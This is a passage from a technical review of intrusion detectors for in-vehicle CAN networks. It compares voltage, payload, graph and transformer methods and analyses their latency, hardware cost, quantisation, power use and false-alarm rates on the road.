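Voltage can also identify the ECU that sent a frame. To send a 0, an ECU puts about 3.5 volts on one CAN wire and 1.5 volts on the other, and the exact levels differ slightly between ECUs. *Viden* (Cho and Shin, 2017) measures these levels as a frame arrives and matches them to the frame's identifier. It discards readings from the acknowledgement bit, when several ECUs drive the wires at once, and builds a voltage profile of the sender from the rest. It has to keep updating the profile because temperature and battery level change the voltages.

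Viden uses voltage to identify the ECU responsible for an attack after another system has detected it. Other designs use voltage for the detection itself. vProfile checks whether a frame's voltages match the ECU that should have sent it, and scored above 99.99% for both precision and recall on two production vehicles. SIMPLE, by Foruhandeh and Man, uses physical features of the signal to detect an attack from a single frame rather than a batch.

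The main drawback of measuring voltage is the extra hardware, since a normal CAN controller passes on only bits. The hardware needed depends on the design. Viden takes 50,000 samples a second, whereas one earlier method needed 2.5 billion. Serag and colleagues warn that an intruder may be able to exploit the detector's regular updates to corrupt what it learns.

*Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (2024), a review of CAN detectors, states that physical fingerprints detect all three classes of attack. This is correct for clock skew, because Cho and Shin's detector treats a missing frame as an extremely late one. But the claim seems too broad for voltage, since a suspended ECU stops transmitting and leaves no signal to measure.

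Clock and voltage fingerprints, like authentication, don't help if the intruder has hijacked the ECU that normally sends the frame, because that ECU's clock and voltages are still normal. Detecting its false data requires reading the payload.

### Payloads and decoded signals

One simple payload check uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between two payloads. A detector can learn the usual range for each identifier and flag anything outside it, without decoding the bits. Suppose one byte holds the speed in km/h. A change from 50 to 51 flips one bit, while a forged jump from 50 to 200 flips six. But an ordinary change from 127 to 128 flips all eight, so a detector trained on motorway driving might accept the forged jump. If later messages repeat the forged speed of 200, the distance between them is zero.

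More capable detectors learn how values normally occur together. A one-class support vector machine, for example, describes each frame or window as a list of numbers. Its score for a new item x, which shows whether the item falls inside the boundary of normal traffic, is:

f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) − ρ

K measures how similar x is to a training example xᵢ. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ, and a negative score triggers an alarm. Only training examples on or outside the boundary get a weight above zero, so the computing needed to score each x depends on how many such examples there are.

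Such a machine can detect an attack only if the attack changes the numbers it receives. The version that Koltai and colleagues tested uses the identifier, its frequency and some statistical features. It averaged an F1 of 0.90 on forged frames with a chosen identifier, but only 0.34 on manipulated signal values, so it seems to detect mainly changes in frequency.

An association rule describes values that usually occur together. The detector groups payload values into typical ranges, then searches windows of normal traffic for combinations that recur. For example, if 200 windows show third gear and a speed of 40 to 60 km/h, and the engine turns at 1,800 to 3,000 revolutions a minute in 196 of them, the rule linking these values holds 98% of the time, and a window that breaks it is suspicious. The association-rule detector in the same study did better on manipulated signals, with an average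 F1 of 0.70. But it scored just 0.14 on suspension attacks, which stop some values from arriving and so leave the rules with little to compare. The n-gram detector and the support vector machine did even worse on those attacks.

Autoencoders can learn more complicated relationships. The compressed version of the input is too small to store every value separately, so the network has to rely on regularities, such as the link between road speed and wheel speed. The usual anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original values x and the rebuilt values x̂:

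error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If the speed frame gives 200 km/h while the wheel, engine and gear readings are all consistent with 50, the autoencoder will probably reconstruct a speed much closer to 50. The large difference between the two speeds then triggers the alarm. This check doesn't depend on the frame's timing or on which ECU sent it, so it works against both masquerade attacks and false data from the genuine sender.

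CANet and CANShield organise the traffic differently before rebuilding it. CANet gives each identifier its own long short-term memory network, which tracks how that identifier's signals change. It combines the states of these networks into one compressed description, from which it rebuilds every signal. CANShield arranges the signals in a grid that shows how each one develops over time, then processes the grid much like an image, using convolutional networks to find patterns within and across signals.

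A related approach predicts the next values instead of rebuilding the current ones. In *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning for Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Thiruloga (2022) presents one such system, LATTE, which predicts with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network and uses a one-class support vector machine to decide whether the traffic is normal. Thiruloga argues that LSTM networks lose track of links between messages that are far apart. The thesis's other system, TENET, therefore uses a convolutional network with attention, a mechanism that learns which earlier messages matter most, and passes the result to a decision tree.

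In *Detecting CAN Masquerade Attacks with Signal Clustering Similarity*, Moriano, Bridges and Iannacone (2022) look at the relationships between signals directly, grouping signals by how closely they move together. The four wheel speeds, for example, would normally form a tight group, and forging one should pull it away from the rest. The groupings differed enough between recordings with and without masquerades to reveal the attacks. The researchers built the method as a forensic tool for examining recordings, so their work doesn't yet show that it could warn a driver in time.

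A payload model needs far more data and computing than a gap rule. A gap rule needs one or two numbers per identifier, and a short recording is enough to learn them. A payload model has to learn how dozens of signals behave together in town, on the motorway, uphill and in reverse. In a car with the Camry's 42 identifiers, a design like CANet would run 42 recurrent networks plus the network that rebuilds the signals.

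CANet and CANShield also need decoded signals. Carmakers keep the signal definitions confidential, so outsiders have to infer the encoding from recorded traffic, as Moriano and colleagues did with a decoder from their own laboratory. A wrong guess about where a signal begins or ends can scramble its values, and the relationships the detector depends on may then disappear. Detectors that work on raw bytes skip decoding but have to find those relationships in much messier data.

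Even with perfect definitions, payload methods miss false values that look plausible. If a car travelling at 50 km/h reports 52, the difference would probably fall within the normal variation between road speed and wheel speed. Some signals also have few other signals to check them against.

### Classifiers that judge each frame

Supervised classifiers can use any of the same evidence, but they learn from labelled attacks which parts of it matter. In the simplest design, the input is a single frame, perhaps with the time since the last frame with the same identifier. A neural network estimates the probability of an attack from this input, and the detector raises an alarm if the estimate is above a threshold, often 0.5.

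A decision tree reaches its verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap is under 6 ms and whether the third byte is above 200. A single tree is usually too crude, so researchers combine many. In gradient boosting, each new tree h corrects the errors that remain after the earlier ones:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

F is the combined prediction after m trees, and η is a small number that limits each tree's influence. Answering the questions takes little computing, but realistic examples of attacks are hard to obtain.

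A detector that judges one frame at a time cannot recognise a forged frame that matches a genuine one in both content and timing. For example, a forged frame that reports 200 km/h can be identical, bit for bit, to one from a car that really is travelling at that speed. High scores on single frames therefore depend on forged frames that look odd in themselves, as floods and random frames generally do. Detecting a masquerade with ordinary values requires context from other frames.

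### Graph and transformer models

Many recent designs add this context by judging windows of traffic or sequences of windows. GUARD-CAN, the system by Kim and Kim, represents each window as a graph, a set of points joined by links. It works as follows in its best configuration:

1. It cuts the traffic into windows of 50 frames. Each frame becomes a point described by nine numbers, which are its payload length and eight payload bytes. Links join each frame to the next.
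2. A small network expands the nine numbers to 16. Three graph layers then mix each frame's numbers with those of its neighbours and produce 32 numbers per frame.
3. The system averages these over the window, which leaves 32 numbers to describe all 50 frames.
4. It puts 50 consecutive windows into a sequence. A gated recurrent unit, which is a simpler relative of the long short-term memory network, estimates the probability that the sequence contains an attack.

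Kim and Kim trained the graph layers to reconstruct attack-free traffic but trained the recurrent unit on labelled attacks, so the whole system is a supervised classifier. It doesn't need the carmaker's signal definitions, and it uses identifiers only indirectly, through the order of the frames.

The graph links only consecutive frames, so it is a simple chain, and after three layers each frame has received information from at most three places away. Speed and wheel-speed frames may be further apart than that. The averaging also dilutes a single forged frame among 49 others, which may be one reason the system generally did worse with larger windows.

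GUARD-CAN was 97.0% accurate on whole sequences. A sequence covers 2,500 frames, or about two seconds at the rate Cho and Shin recorded on their Honda, and counts as an attack if any frame is malicious. When Kim and Kim used the same model to identify which windows contained attacks, accuracy fell to 86.8% or 92.8%, depending on how they combined the overlapping predictions. They tested floods, random frames, replays and spoofing, but not masquerades as a separate class. They also used a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so the results don't show that the system could run in a car.

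Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, can connect frames that are further apart. Gyftodimos, Chiotis and colleagues (2026) sort traffic by identifier and cut it into windows of 15 frames. Each frame contributes its eight payload bytes and the time since the previous one. The transformer compares every frame in the window with every other, learns which comparisons matter, and summarises the window in 64 numbers. Boosted trees then estimate what share of the window is normal and what share belongs to each of three attack types. If 5 of the 15 frames are forged, the correct attack share is one-third.

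This design is fairly small for a transformer, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window length, from 225 for 15 frames to 10,000 for 100. Waiting for the window to fill may be a bigger concern. Fifteen frames take 150 ms if one arrives every 10 ms, but the slowest regular frames in the Camry were 5 seconds apart, so 15 of them take 75 seconds.

Sorting by identifier also separates signals that may be useful to compare. A window that contains only speed frames can reveal a sudden jump to 200 km/h, but not a mismatch between the reported speed and the wheel speeds. The test data also don't show whether the model can detect a masquerade, because the impersonation attack they include appears to be another mislabelled fabrication attack, according to Koltai and colleagues.

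The newer models combine evidence that older detectors used separately, but their published tests mostly cover attacks that timing rules can also detect. The table compares typical designs from each family, and a detector that combines several kinds of evidence can detect more.

| Family | Evidence | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and frequency | Gaps between frames, or frames per window | Fabrication; suspension if the rule checks for missing frames | Well-timed masquerade; attacks on irregular frames | Very low |
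| Identifier order (n-grams) | Runs of consecutive identifiers | Fabrication | Most masquerades; often suspension | Low, but memory grows with the length of the runs |
| Entropy | Mix of identifiers in a window | Floods and random frames | Masquerade; small-scale fabrication | Low |
| Clock skew | Gradual drift in arrival times | Fabrication, suspension and masquerade | False data from the genuine sender | Moderate; has to wait for batches of frames |
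| Voltage | Electrical levels of each sender | Fabrication and masquerade | Suspension; false data from the genuine sender | Extra hardware and regular updates |
| Payloads and signals | Values and how they relate | Masquerade, fabrication and false data from the genuine sender, if the values are implausible | Plausible false values; often suspension | High; much data and often confidential definitions |
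| Single-frame classifiers | Features learned from labelled attacks | Attacks similar to the training examples | Many new attacks; masquerade with ordinary values | Low to moderate to run; labelled attacks are hard to obtain |
| Graph and transformer models | Patterns across many frames | Mainly fabrication in the tests described here; masquerade is possible in principle | Many new attacks, if the final stage is supervised | Usually high; has to wait for windows to fill |

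## How fast must a detector be, and what does it cost to run?

Detectors that can recognise a masquerade attack tend to need the most computing power, and most ECUs have little to spare. Whether a detector is fast enough depends on two different times, which papers often treat as one.

### Inference latency and detection delay

Inference latency is the time a detector needs to compute a verdict once it has its input. Detection delay runs from the start of the attack to the alarm, so it also includes everything that happens before the computing starts:

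detection delay = time to collect enough traffic + time in a queue + inference latency

Suppose a detector analyzes data in one-second windows and takes 1 ms to process each window. An intruder who starts at the beginning of a window and sends a forged command every 10 ms gets about 100 commands through before the detector produces a result. A processor ten times as fast would shorten that delay by less than 0.1%.

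Published latencies often leave out the time spent collecting frames. *A Lightweight FPGA-based IDS-ECU Architecture for Automotive CAN* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2024) gives the example of GIDS, a detector that checks 64 frames at a time and has a reported latency of 5.89 ms. Even at CAN's top speed, 64 full frames take 8.3 ms to arrive, for a total of about 14 ms. At a more typical 2,000 frames a second, collecting them takes 32 ms and the total is about 38 ms.

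Smaller windows fill sooner but contain less evidence. Khandelwal and Shreejith found that windows of 10 or 50 identifiers were too short for the anomaly detector in their dual system to learn normal patterns well, so they settled on 100. They say such a window fills in 1 ms at 10,000 frames per second, but 100 frames at that rate take 10 ms. At 2,000 frames per second, filling the window takes 50 ms, and the computation adds only 0.42 ms.

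### How much time is there for each frame?

A detector also has to keep up with the traffic, or frames pile up in its queue. A full classical frame has 108 bits and is followed by a gap of at least three more, so it takes up at least 111 bits of bus time, or 222 microseconds at 500 kbit/s. Most buses aren't always full. According to Khandelwal and Shreejith, a busy high-speed network averages over 2,000 frames a second, which leaves about half a millisecond for each.

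| Traffic | Frames per second | Time for each frame |
|---|---|---|
| Busy network, average load | 2,000 | 500 microseconds |
| 500 kbit/s, nothing but full frames | about 4,500 | 222 microseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s, nothing but full frames | about 9,000 | 111 microseconds |
| 500 kbit/s, nothing but frames without data | about 10,600 | 94 microseconds |

The last three rows ignore the extra bits that senders insert, so the real limits are slightly looser. These limits matter most when an intruder floods the bus with frames, because a detector that copes with average traffic may then fall behind. A simple count of frames would still reveal the flood.

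*Android Head Units vs. in-Vehicle ECUs* mentions a much tighter limit. In recordings from three vehicle networks, the gap between frames was usually around 200 microseconds, but it can shrink to three bits, or 6 microseconds at 500 kbit/s. A detector has to meet the 6-microsecond limit only if it must finish before the next frame begins. If it can hold one frame in memory while another arrives, it has at least the 94 microseconds in the table.

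Other limits depend on how soon the car must act on the detector's result. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) cites a US Department of Transportation range of 10 to 100 ms for critical services such as collision warnings, and concludes that a detector must process each packet in under 10 ms. That may be a reasonable limit on delay, but it is far too long to spend processing each frame. A detector that spent 10 ms on every frame could handle only 100 a second. If 2,000 arrived each second, it would be 1,900 frames behind after the first second, which is 19 seconds of work.

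### Why timings on graphics processors mislead

In many papers, researchers time their detectors on graphics processors, which do the same calculation on many items at once. They measure how long the detector takes to process a large batch of recorded frames, then divide by the number of frames. This average is shorter than the time it takes to classify any single frame.

One detector in Khandelwal and Shreejith's comparison took 890 ms to process 5,000 frames on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer with a graphics processor. That averages 0.18 ms a frame, well within the half-millisecond limit. But at 2,000 frames a second, 5,000 frames take 2.5 seconds to arrive. If the detector must wait for the whole batch, it gives a result 3.4 seconds after the first frame arrives.

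The same researchers also ran one of their own networks on a powerful Nvidia A6000 graphics card, one message at a time. Each message took 35 ms to process, during which another 70 would arrive on a busy bus. Moving small amounts of data to and from the card took up part of that time. The same network took 0.24 ms per message on a much smaller circuit beside the ECU's processor.

Inference time also varies greatly between platforms. In *FedLiTeCAN* (2025), one small transformer takes 0.018 ms per sample on a graphics processor, 0.076 ms on an ordinary processor and 0.608 ms on a Jetson Nano, another small computer. The paper reports that the Jetson Nano processes 16,440 samples a second, but at 0.608 ms each it could process only about 1,640 a second one after another. If a sample is a single frame, 16,440 a second is ample for a busy bus and 1,640 is too few. *STATGRAPH* (2023), which compares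 several detectors on cloud and in-vehicle computers, also concludes that inference time depends heavily on the hardware.

### Four places to run a detector

*SecCAN* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2025) describes four ways to fit a detector into a car. In the first three, the detector cannot start until the CAN controller, the circuit that turns the bus's electrical signals into frames, has received the whole frame.

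| Placement | Extra hardware | Analysis starts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software task on an existing ECU | None | After the frame is complete | Competes with the ECU's own work for time and memory |
| Dedicated computer | A whole computer | After the frame is complete | Cost, weight, wiring and power |
| Accelerator attached to an ECU | A special circuit, often on the same chip | After the frame is complete | Needs a larger chip, and software still has to handle the results |
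| Inside the CAN controller | A special circuit in the controller | When the last data byte arrives | Needs a redesigned controller |

A dedicated computer is the easiest option to add to a finished car. The Raspberry Pi that Blevins and colleagues plugged into a diagnostic port detected the bus speed automatically and signalled alarms with small lights. While it learned the car's timing, the driver would ideally use as many of the car's functions as possible. The device had a 1.4 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory, far more than a timing rule needs.

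Many cars already have a fairly powerful computer in the dashboard. Andreica and colleagues ran tree-based classifiers on two Android entertainment units, and the three fastest took between 6 and 16 microseconds per classical frame. Getting accurate arrival times was harder, because a USB adapter shifted them by up to 2 ms for a frame due every 10 ms and lost some frames. A Raspberry Pi that forwarded the traffic over Wi-Fi kept the times almost intact. An entertainment unit is also easier to compromise than most ECUs, and the Jeep attackers got in through one.

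A connected car could instead send its traffic to a remote server. In *CANMentor* (2026), a small detector in the vehicle classifies each window in about 0.6 ms, and a large language model in the cloud checks selected windows. The large model takes 27 to 34 ms, excluding transmission, which Andreica and colleagues put at tens to hundreds of milliseconds or more. If the cloud result arrives too late, the vehicle keeps its own result and uses the cloud's for later training. This division seems sensible, since the car still needs a detector when it loses its connection, for example in a tunnel.

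### Measurements on automotive microcontrollers

Most ECUs contain a microcontroller, a single chip with a modest processor and a small memory. Andreica and colleagues trained four supervised classifiers on traffic from a Dacia Duster and ran them on three automotive models. One was a single decision tree. Random forest and extra trees both combine the votes of many trees, and AdaBoost adds up the weighted votes of many simple classifiers. The times are averages in microseconds for one classical frame:

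| Microcontroller | Clock speed | Single tree | Random forest | Extra trees | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S12XE (2006) | 50 MHz | 4,300 | 3,880 | 37,900 | 1,570,000 |
| Infineon TC224 (2015) | 133 MHz | 0.59 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 5,320 |
| Infineon TC397 (2018) | 300 MHz | 0.71 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 113 |

On both Infineon chips, the three tree methods take only a few microseconds, well within every budget above. AdaBoost meets the half-millisecond budget on the newer chip but takes ten times that long on the older one. On the S12XE, which is typical of cheap controllers such as those for tyre-pressure monitoring, even a single tree takes over eight times the budget, and AdaBoost takes more than 1.5 seconds per frame.

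A time measured on one chip can't be scaled to another by comparing their clock speeds. The TC224's clock is less than three times as fast as the S12XE's, but it ran the single tree about 7,000 times as fast. The researchers converted the classifiers automatically from Python and used the standard compiler settings, so code written for the older S12XE might run much faster.

With more complex traffic, memory became a bigger problem than speed. Another recording came from a CAN FD network that connected driver-assistance radars, with more than 80 identifiers and frames of up to 64 bytes. On the TC224, the single tree grew from under 1 kB to 104 kB, and the random forest grew to 476 kB, more than 40% of the chip's program memory. The extra-trees classifier needed over 1.5 MB and didn't fit. The single tree and the random forest still took under 12 microseconds a frame.

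These classifiers look only for altered payloads, so a timing check runs first to catch floods and replays. In a live test with Duster traffic, the two stages together flagged 14% of harmless frames. The number of false alarms was the same with every classifier tested, so the timing check probably caused nearly all of them. The researchers blame small shifts in arrival times that occur when frames delay one another on the bus.

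*System-Level Feasibility Constraints for In-Vehicle Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) concludes that microcontroller-based ECUs can support only lightweight detectors that check messages individually, and that learned detectors need the more powerful computers that control whole areas of a car. This seems right for neural networks but too broad for all learned detectors, since a small decision tree is also learned. The paper also covers worst-case times. A braking ECU must finish its control calculations on schedule every time, so a detector that shares its processor needs a guaranteed maximum running time, which the averages in the table don't provide.

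### Quantisation and pruning

Engineers can make a neural network small enough for a car by quantisation, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits. Training normally uses 32 bits for each number. In the simplest form of quantisation, each weight w is divided by a fixed step s and rounded to a whole number q:

q = round(w / s), so that w ≈ q × s

A four-bit integer q can take 16 values, for example from −8 to 7. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 4, which represents 0.4. The network also rounds the intermediate results that pass between its layers. The memory it needs shrinks in proportion to the number of bits, and circuits that multiply small whole numbers are smaller and use less energy.

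Rounding a network to fewer bits after training can greatly increase its false positives. In *A Lightweight FPGA-based IDS-ECU Architecture*, Khandelwal and Shreejith rounded a trained network to 8 bits, and its false-positive rate on recordings with random frames rose from 0.04% to 2.8%. Training it further with the rounding in place brought the rate back to 0.04%. For still lower precision, researchers usually include the rounding from the start of training, so the network learns weights that tolerate it.

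Khandelwal and Shreejith (2024), in *Exploring Highly Quantised Neural Networks for Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN*, measured how much accuracy each bit buys. They trained the same network, with 54,824 adjustable numbers, at three precisions and tested each version on 180,000 messages:

| Precision | Wrong verdicts | Estimated running cost (4-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 31 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 74 | 0.67 |
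| 2 bits | 147 | 0.27 |

The detector's parameters would take up about 219 kB at 32 bits each but only 14 kB at 2 bits. The 2-bit version was chosen because its accuracy was still above 99.9%. But it made nearly five times as many mistakes as the 4-bit version, and whether the memory saved justifies them depends on how serious each mistake is on the road.

Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little. Khandelwal and Shreejith pruned the autoencoder in their dual system by halving its number of filters, the pattern detectors in its convolutional layers. Power while running fell from 4.89 watts in their earlier version to 3.11 watts, but the time per block hardly changed. They also moved the network to a smaller accelerator, so the drop in power can't be attributed to pruning alone.

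Quantising the same autoencoder to 8 bits left its results on floods and random frames almost unchanged. For attacks that send manipulated data under genuine identifiers, recall on recordings from a Hyundai Sonata fell from 96.8% to 94.2%. These attacks disturb the traffic least, so the small errors added by rounding may hide some of them. Rounding also changed the size of the reconstruction errors, so the researchers had to reset the alarm threshold.

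### Accelerators attached to an ECU

Khandelwal and Shreejith's laboratory at Trinity College Dublin has built a series of these detectors. All of them run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a designer can rearrange after manufacture. Their FPGAs also contain ordinary processor cores, which serve as the ECU and run the car's software while the programmable part runs the detector.

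*A Lightweight Multi-Attack CAN Intrusion Detection System on Hybrid FPGAs* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2024) describes an 8-bit convolutional network that processed four identifiers at a time. It took 0.43 ms per message, and the whole board drew 2 watts, compared with 54 watts for a similar network on a graphics card. A pair of 8-bit networks that also used the payload cut the time to 0.24 ms. *Quantised Neural Network Accelerators for Low-Power IDS in Automotive Networks* (Khandelwal, Walsh and Shreejith, 2024) describes 4-bit networks that took 0.12 ms, although each detected only one kind of attack. A 2-bit network detected three kinds and took 0.11 ms.

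Going from 4 bits to 2 saved almost no time, perhaps because moving data between the processor and the accelerator had become a large part of the total time. In the 2-bit system, responding each time the accelerator finished kept one processor core up to 40% busy at the highest message rate. The researchers suggest that the accelerator should interrupt the processor only when it finds a threat.

The two detectors in the 2026 dual system run at the same time on one chip. The supervised classifier converts each frame into 20 four-bit numbers and processes them in two halves with a small recurrent network. It retains no information from earlier frames. Each classification takes 0.25 ms, including the time to return the result to the processor, and uses 0.8 millijoules. That allows about 4,000 frames a second, which is twice the average load of a busy network but slightly fewer than a fully loaded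 500 kbit/s bus can carry.

The anomaly detector takes 0.42 ms and 1.1 millijoules to check a block of 100 frames. One buffer collects new identifiers while the network processes the other. The detector therefore keeps up easily, and almost all of its delay comes from waiting for the block to fill. An alarm from either detector alerts the ECU.

This anomaly detector needs little computation partly because it reads only identifiers. NovelADS, another system in Khandelwal and Shreejith's comparison, learns from normal traffic and reads payloads as well as identifiers. It took 128.7 ms to process 100 frames on a Jetson Nano. At 2,000 frames a second, 100 frames arrive every 50 ms, so NovelADS would fall steadily behind. The two systems ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough. None of the accelerators from Dublin runs a true anomaly detector that reads payloads, the kind most likely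 to detect a new masquerade attack.

### SecCAN: a detector inside the CAN controller

SecCAN avoids most of the data transfers by putting the detector inside the CAN controller. As the controller decodes a frame, it copies the identifier and each data byte into a small buffer. When the last data byte arrives, the detector starts processing the frame along with the previous traffic it has stored, while the controller is still receiving the checksum and the end of the frame. The controller attaches the result to the frame and passes both to the ECU, whose software needs no extra steps to get it.

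The detector is a supervised 4-bit neural network classifier with layers of 64, 32 and 1 units. Khandelwal and Shreejith replayed recorded traffic to it on a development board. It misclassified 11 of 150,000 messages from one dataset and 25 of 75,000 from another, though the attacks in these datasets are fairly easy to recognise.

At 1 Mbit/s, the detector takes 36.5 microseconds, and the researchers report an available window of 37.376 microseconds. The window starts when the controller has decoded the last data byte and ends when it marks the frame as received. Its length doesn't depend on the number of data bytes, because the detector starts only after the last one. On a 500 kbit/s bus, the window would be about twice as long.

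However, the window is longer than the rest of a normal frame. The checksum, acknowledgement and end-of-frame fields total 25 bits, which take 25 microseconds plus a little for inserted bits. Khandelwal and Shreejith count the time for error flags as part of reception, which may explain the difference. So the verdict should be ready when the ECU reads the frame, but probably too late to stop the frame on the bus.

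The detector runs at 16 MHz, like the controller, and takes 584 clock cycles, or 36.5 microseconds. The researchers say it could run at 100 MHz if it used more energy and more of the chip. At that speed, the same number of cycles would take about 6 microseconds.

To achieve its speed, SecCAN uses 68,888 of the FPGA's basic logic cells, nearly 78 times the 887 that a standard CAN controller uses. It also takes up 60% of the cells that can serve as small memories. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as less than 30% "compared to a standard CAN controller", but that figure is a share of the whole FPGA, not the increase over the controller's size. The network is so large because the designers gave every calculation its own circuit instead of reusing a few circuits in turn. A big research chip has room for this, but a carmaker that wanted it in dozens of cheap controllers would have to pay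 for the extra silicon in each.

### How much power does a detector use?

SecCAN uses 73.7 microjoules a frame, less than a tenth of what the classifier in the dual system needs. Energy per frame is easier to judge as power, which is the energy of one verdict multiplied by the number of verdicts a second. These figures assume 2,000 frames a second:

| Detector | What it judges | Inference latency | Energy per verdict | Power |
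|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit pair | Four frames, after each new one | 0.24 ms | 0.9 mJ | 1.8 W |
| 4-bit network, one attack type | Recent frames, after each new one | 0.12 ms | 0.25 mJ | 0.5 W |
| 2-bit network | Four frames, after each new one | 0.11 ms | 0.23 mJ | 0.46 W |
| Dual system, supervised classifier | One frame | 0.25 ms | 0.8 mJ | 1.6 W |
| Dual system, anomaly detector | 100 identifiers | 0.42 ms | 1.1 mJ | 0.02 W |
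| SecCAN | Current and previous frames | 0.0365 ms | 0.074 mJ | 0.15 W |

Any one of these detectors would add little to a car's power use, since an ordinary headlamp bulb draws about 55 watts. The differences matter more if a carmaker puts a detector in every ECU. In a car with 50 ECUs, the dual system's classifier would use 80 watts in total and SecCAN about 7.

The figures in the table are only roughly comparable, because the papers don't all count the same things. For the 8-bit pair, Khandelwal and Shreejith divided the power of the whole device, 3.76 watts, by the number of messages it could process each second. But the device drew 3.43 watts when idle, so the detector added only 0.33 watts, or about 0.08 millijoules a message, which is close to SecCAN's figure. For an ECU that has to be on anyway, only the added energy is relevant.

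One published energy comparison also seems to contain an error. In the dual-system paper, Khandelwal and Shreejith give the 8-bit pair's energy use as 1.96 millijoules and conclude that their new classifier uses less than half as much. Their original paper gives 0.9 millijoules for the pair and 1.96 joules for the same network on a graphics card, so they probably copied the wrong number into the later paper. With the original figure, the new classifier uses about 11% less energy than the pair.

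### Research boards and production hardware

A detector that is "lightweight" on a research board may not fit in an ordinary ECU. The FPGA in most of these tests has four processor cores that run at up to 1.2 GHz, two more cores for time-critical work, and room for tens of thousands of logic cells in the detector alone. The Infineon TC224 has one core at 133 MHz and 96 kB of working memory, while a Raspberry Pi with 1 GB has about ten thousand times as much memory. Galtieri (2026) warns that deep learning models need expensive hardware and may still take hundreds of milliseconds.

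In some respects the research boards are slower than a production ECU would be. They run Linux, which adds delays that a simpler operating system would avoid, and they take longer to start. The board with the 8-bit pair took 8.9 seconds from power-on until the detector was ready, during which an intruder could attack. Khandelwal and Shreejith estimate that starting from built-in flash memory, as most ECUs do, would be about eight times as fast, which would still leave the car unguarded for about a second each time it starts.

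*Toward a Real-Time Intrusion Detection System for Modern In-Vehicle Networks* presents a convolutional neural network for low-cost embedded hardware and tests it on an FPGA with traffic from CAN, CAN FD and automotive Ethernet, which is faster than the other two.

Production microcontrollers are also gaining circuits for this kind of work. Infineon's AURIX TC4x family, the successor to the generations that Andreica and colleagues tested, has a unit that applies one instruction to many numbers at once. *Automotive microcontroller with AI acceleration* (Fischer, 2026) describes the Stellar P3E, which STMicroelectronics calls the first automotive microcontroller with a built-in AI accelerator. The company says that it computes results within microseconds and is up to 30 times as efficient as an ordinary microcontroller core. These figures are for AI tasks in general, such as predicting when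 a part will need maintenance. An intrusion detector would have to share the chip with the car's control software and meet a guaranteed deadline.

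## How many false alarms would a detector raise on the road?

A detector that checks every frame on a busy bus classifies about 2,000 frames a second, nearly all of them harmless. Even a tiny error rate can therefore mean thousands of false alarms an hour and hardly any real ones.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about ordinary computer networks. It began with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a test result.

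Bayes' rule gives the exact figure. With I for an intrusion, A for an alarm and ¬ for "not", it reads:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

P(I|A) is the probability that an alarm is real, also called precision. P(I) is the base rate, the share of items that are hostile. P(A|I) is recall, and P(A|¬I) is the false-positive rate.

Suppose that one frame in a million is hostile, recall is 99.9% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%:

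P(I|A) = (0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In a billion frames, the detector catches 999 of the 1,000 hostile ones but also flags 999,999 harmless ones. Perfect recall would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million would make about half of the alarms real.

Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large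 ships suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A driver has no way to check an alarm and might lose faith sooner.

One hostile frame in a million is a high estimate for a car. At 2,000 frames a second, it means about seven hostile frames in every hour of driving, and most cars will probably never carry one. However, hostile frames arrive in bursts, so a detector usually gets many chances to notice an attack, which makes a low recall per frame less worrying. Axelsson concedes a similar point about anomaly detectors, since his calculation assumes that each intrusion affects a single event. These extra chances don't reduce false alarms, which come from harmless traffic whether or not anyone attacks the car.

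### From rates to alarms per hour

The conversion is simple:

false alarms per hour = harmless items judged per second × 3,600 × false-positive rate

A detector that classifies each frame separately, at 2,000 frames a second, makes 7.2 million classifications an hour. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 500,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, with one monitored bus per car and the same average error rate in every car.

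| False-positive rate | False alarms per hour, one car | False alarms per day, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72,000 | 36 billion |
| 0.1% | 7,200 | 3.6 billion |
| 0.01% | 720 | 360 million |
| 1 in a million | 7.2 | 3.6 million |
| 1.4 in ten million | 1 | 500,000 |
| 3.8 in ten billion | 0.0027 (one a year) | 1,370 |

At an average speed of 50 km/h, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% comes to 144 false alarms per kilometre. The 0.04% that Khandelwal and Shreejith recovered by retraining their 8-bit network would mean 2,880 false alarms an hour. The 14% in the live test by Andreica and colleagues would mean about a million an hour, although the traffic in their test may have been lighter.

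Most drivers would be satisfied with the false alarm rate in the bottom row, but it would still create a lot of work for a carmaker's security staff. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, and so clears 48 in an eight-hour shift, the fleet needs 29 analysts working every day on false alarms alone.

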